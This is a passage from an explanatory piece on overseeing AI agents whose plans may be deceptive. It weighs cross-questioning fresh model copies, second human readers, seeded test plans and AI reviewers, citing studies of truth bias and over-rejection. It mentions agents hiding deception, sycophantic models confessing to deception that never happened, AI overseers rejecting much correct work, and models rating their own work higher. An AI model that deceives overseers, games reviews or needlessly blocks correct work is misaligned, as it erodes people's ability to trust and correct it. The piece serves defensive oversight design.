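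An AI is easier to question than a person in one respect, because an overseer can put the same question to several fresh copies that haven't seen one another's answers, and then compare the answers. But agreement might only mean that the copies share a mistake. Leading questions are also risky because models tend to agree with their users, so an honest agent accused of hiding something could apologise for a deception that never happened. At three minutes for a look-up and a question, questioning every plan would take two hours a day. It makes more sense to question only the agents whose plans already contain something odd.

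### Second readers

A second reader can catch what the first one misses for any reason, including tiredness. If each reader catches 60% of deceptive plans and their misses are unrelated, together they catch:

1 − (1 − 0.6)² = 84%

Two readers' misses are probably related, because a well-written plan is likely to fool both. Suppose each reader catches 90% of the clumsy half of deceptive plans and 30% of the skilful half. Each catches 60% overall, but together they catch only 75%. The pair also raises more false alarms and doubles the reading time, which adds eight hours for 40 plans.

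Readers may also take less care because they know that someone else will look. If this lowered each reader's hit rate from 60% to 37%, the pair would catch about as many problems as one careful reader. An organisation can test for this by comparing how many seeded plans overseers catch when they read alone and when they know a colleague will also read. It can also hide each reader's decision from the other, although this doesn't stop them from relying on each other.

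Experiments in which people search images give mixed support for adding a second reader. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* describes an experiment by Kunar and colleagues in which pairs missed fewer targets than single readers in a simulated mammogram task. Becker and colleagues cite another, by Wolfe's group, in which a second person didn't reduce the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a 2016 study, found that seeding the work with known cases didn't improve sensitivity over having two people screen. The choice between seeding and a second reader may therefore depend mostly on time, and four seeded plans take a tenth as long as a second reader.

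Dividing the work could reduce both the misses that come from looking for several things at once and the temptation to rely on a colleague. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* also describes a study by Menneer and colleagues in which people missed fewer rare targets when each searched for a different type than when everyone searched for all of them. One overseer could check permissions against records while another looked for missing steps and broken promises. Each would know that nobody else was doing their part, but that also means nobody would catch what they missed.

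### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer doesn't get bored by the 35th plan, and an organisation can start a fresh copy for each plan so that a run of honest ones doesn't lead it to expect another. Each copy can still lean towards belief or disbelief from the start.

Early language models were strongly inclined to believe what they read. Markowitz and Hancock (2024), in *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, found that people judged 59% to 64% of messages honest, while models of the time, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, judged 67% to 99% of them honest. GPT-4 also didn't suspect deception unless the researchers asked about it. A reviewer like that would have shared the overseer's main weakness, the tendency to believe.

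By June 2025, results were more varied. Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025), in *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, asked eight models whether hotel reviews were honest, using a set in which half were. In the main comparison, models that reason step by step before answering judged 59% of the reviews honest on average, compared with 71% for other models. Individual models varied widely. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged 91% honest, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged 45% honest, a slight lean towards disbelief.

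A warning could make a model worse at telling fake reviews from honest ones. With a neutral question, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku recognised 92% of the honest reviews and 33% of the fakes. When the researchers told it, truthfully, that half were fake, it recognised 61% of the honest reviews and 50% of the fakes, and its d′ fell from about 1.0 to 0.3. OpenAI's o3 caught 59% of the fakes with a neutral question and 75% when the question mentioned that a review might be deceptive, but only 60% when the researchers told it the base rate. An organisation therefore can't assume that an adversarial instruction will improve an AI reviewer, or that two similar instructions will have similar effects.

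Newer models can also be too suspicious. In September 2026, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested five AI overseers on restaurant recommendations that were either right or broke one of the user's requirements. Some came with an account of how carefully the recommending assistant had checked its work. A common worry is that such accounts make AI overseers gullible. Instead, the overseers caught at least 99% of the errors on average whatever the account said, but some rejected far more correct recommendations:

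| AI overseer | Correct work rejected, with no account | Correct work rejected, with the most elaborate account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% | 96% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% | 75% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | 22% and 26% | 30% and 37% |

All five overseers became more willing to reject work (the criterion fell), but their ability to tell correct work from incorrect work (d′) hardly changed. The rise in rejections for the two Claude models was small enough that it could be due to chance. Much of the problem came from customer reviews that didn't name the restaurant they were about. Adding the name cut Qwen's rejections from 96% to 65%, but elaborate accounts still made three of the five overseers reject more correct work. Qwen's confidence didn't help identify its mistakes, since it was about as confident when it wrongly rejected a recommendation as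 when it correctly accepted one.

Chen and colleagues calculate that, if half the work is wrong, the stricter judgement is worthwhile only when a missed error is about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. If only 1 plan in 100 were deceptive, a missed error would have to be about 1,500 times as bad. An AI reviewer is also supposed to save the overseer's attention, but one that rejected 60% of honest plans would send back about 24 of the day's 40, and the overseer would need four hours to clear them at ten minutes each.

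These results don't show that AI reviewers can catch skilful deception. The overseers always had the evidence of each error in front of them, whereas the evidence against a deceptive plan may be in a record that the reviewer has to find. One simple precaution is to remove an agent's claims about its own diligence before the reviewer reads the plan, and to attach the records that the plan refers to. Another is to have the plan reviewed by a different model from the one that wrote it, because Chen and colleagues cite evidence that models rate their own work more highly.

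Testing an AI reviewer takes much less human time than testing a person. An overseer would need 32 hours to read the 160 seeded plans. If a model reads them instead, people only have to write them. An organisation could add several hundred plans known to be honest, measure d′ and c before relying on the reviewer, and repeat the test whenever the model or its instructions changed.
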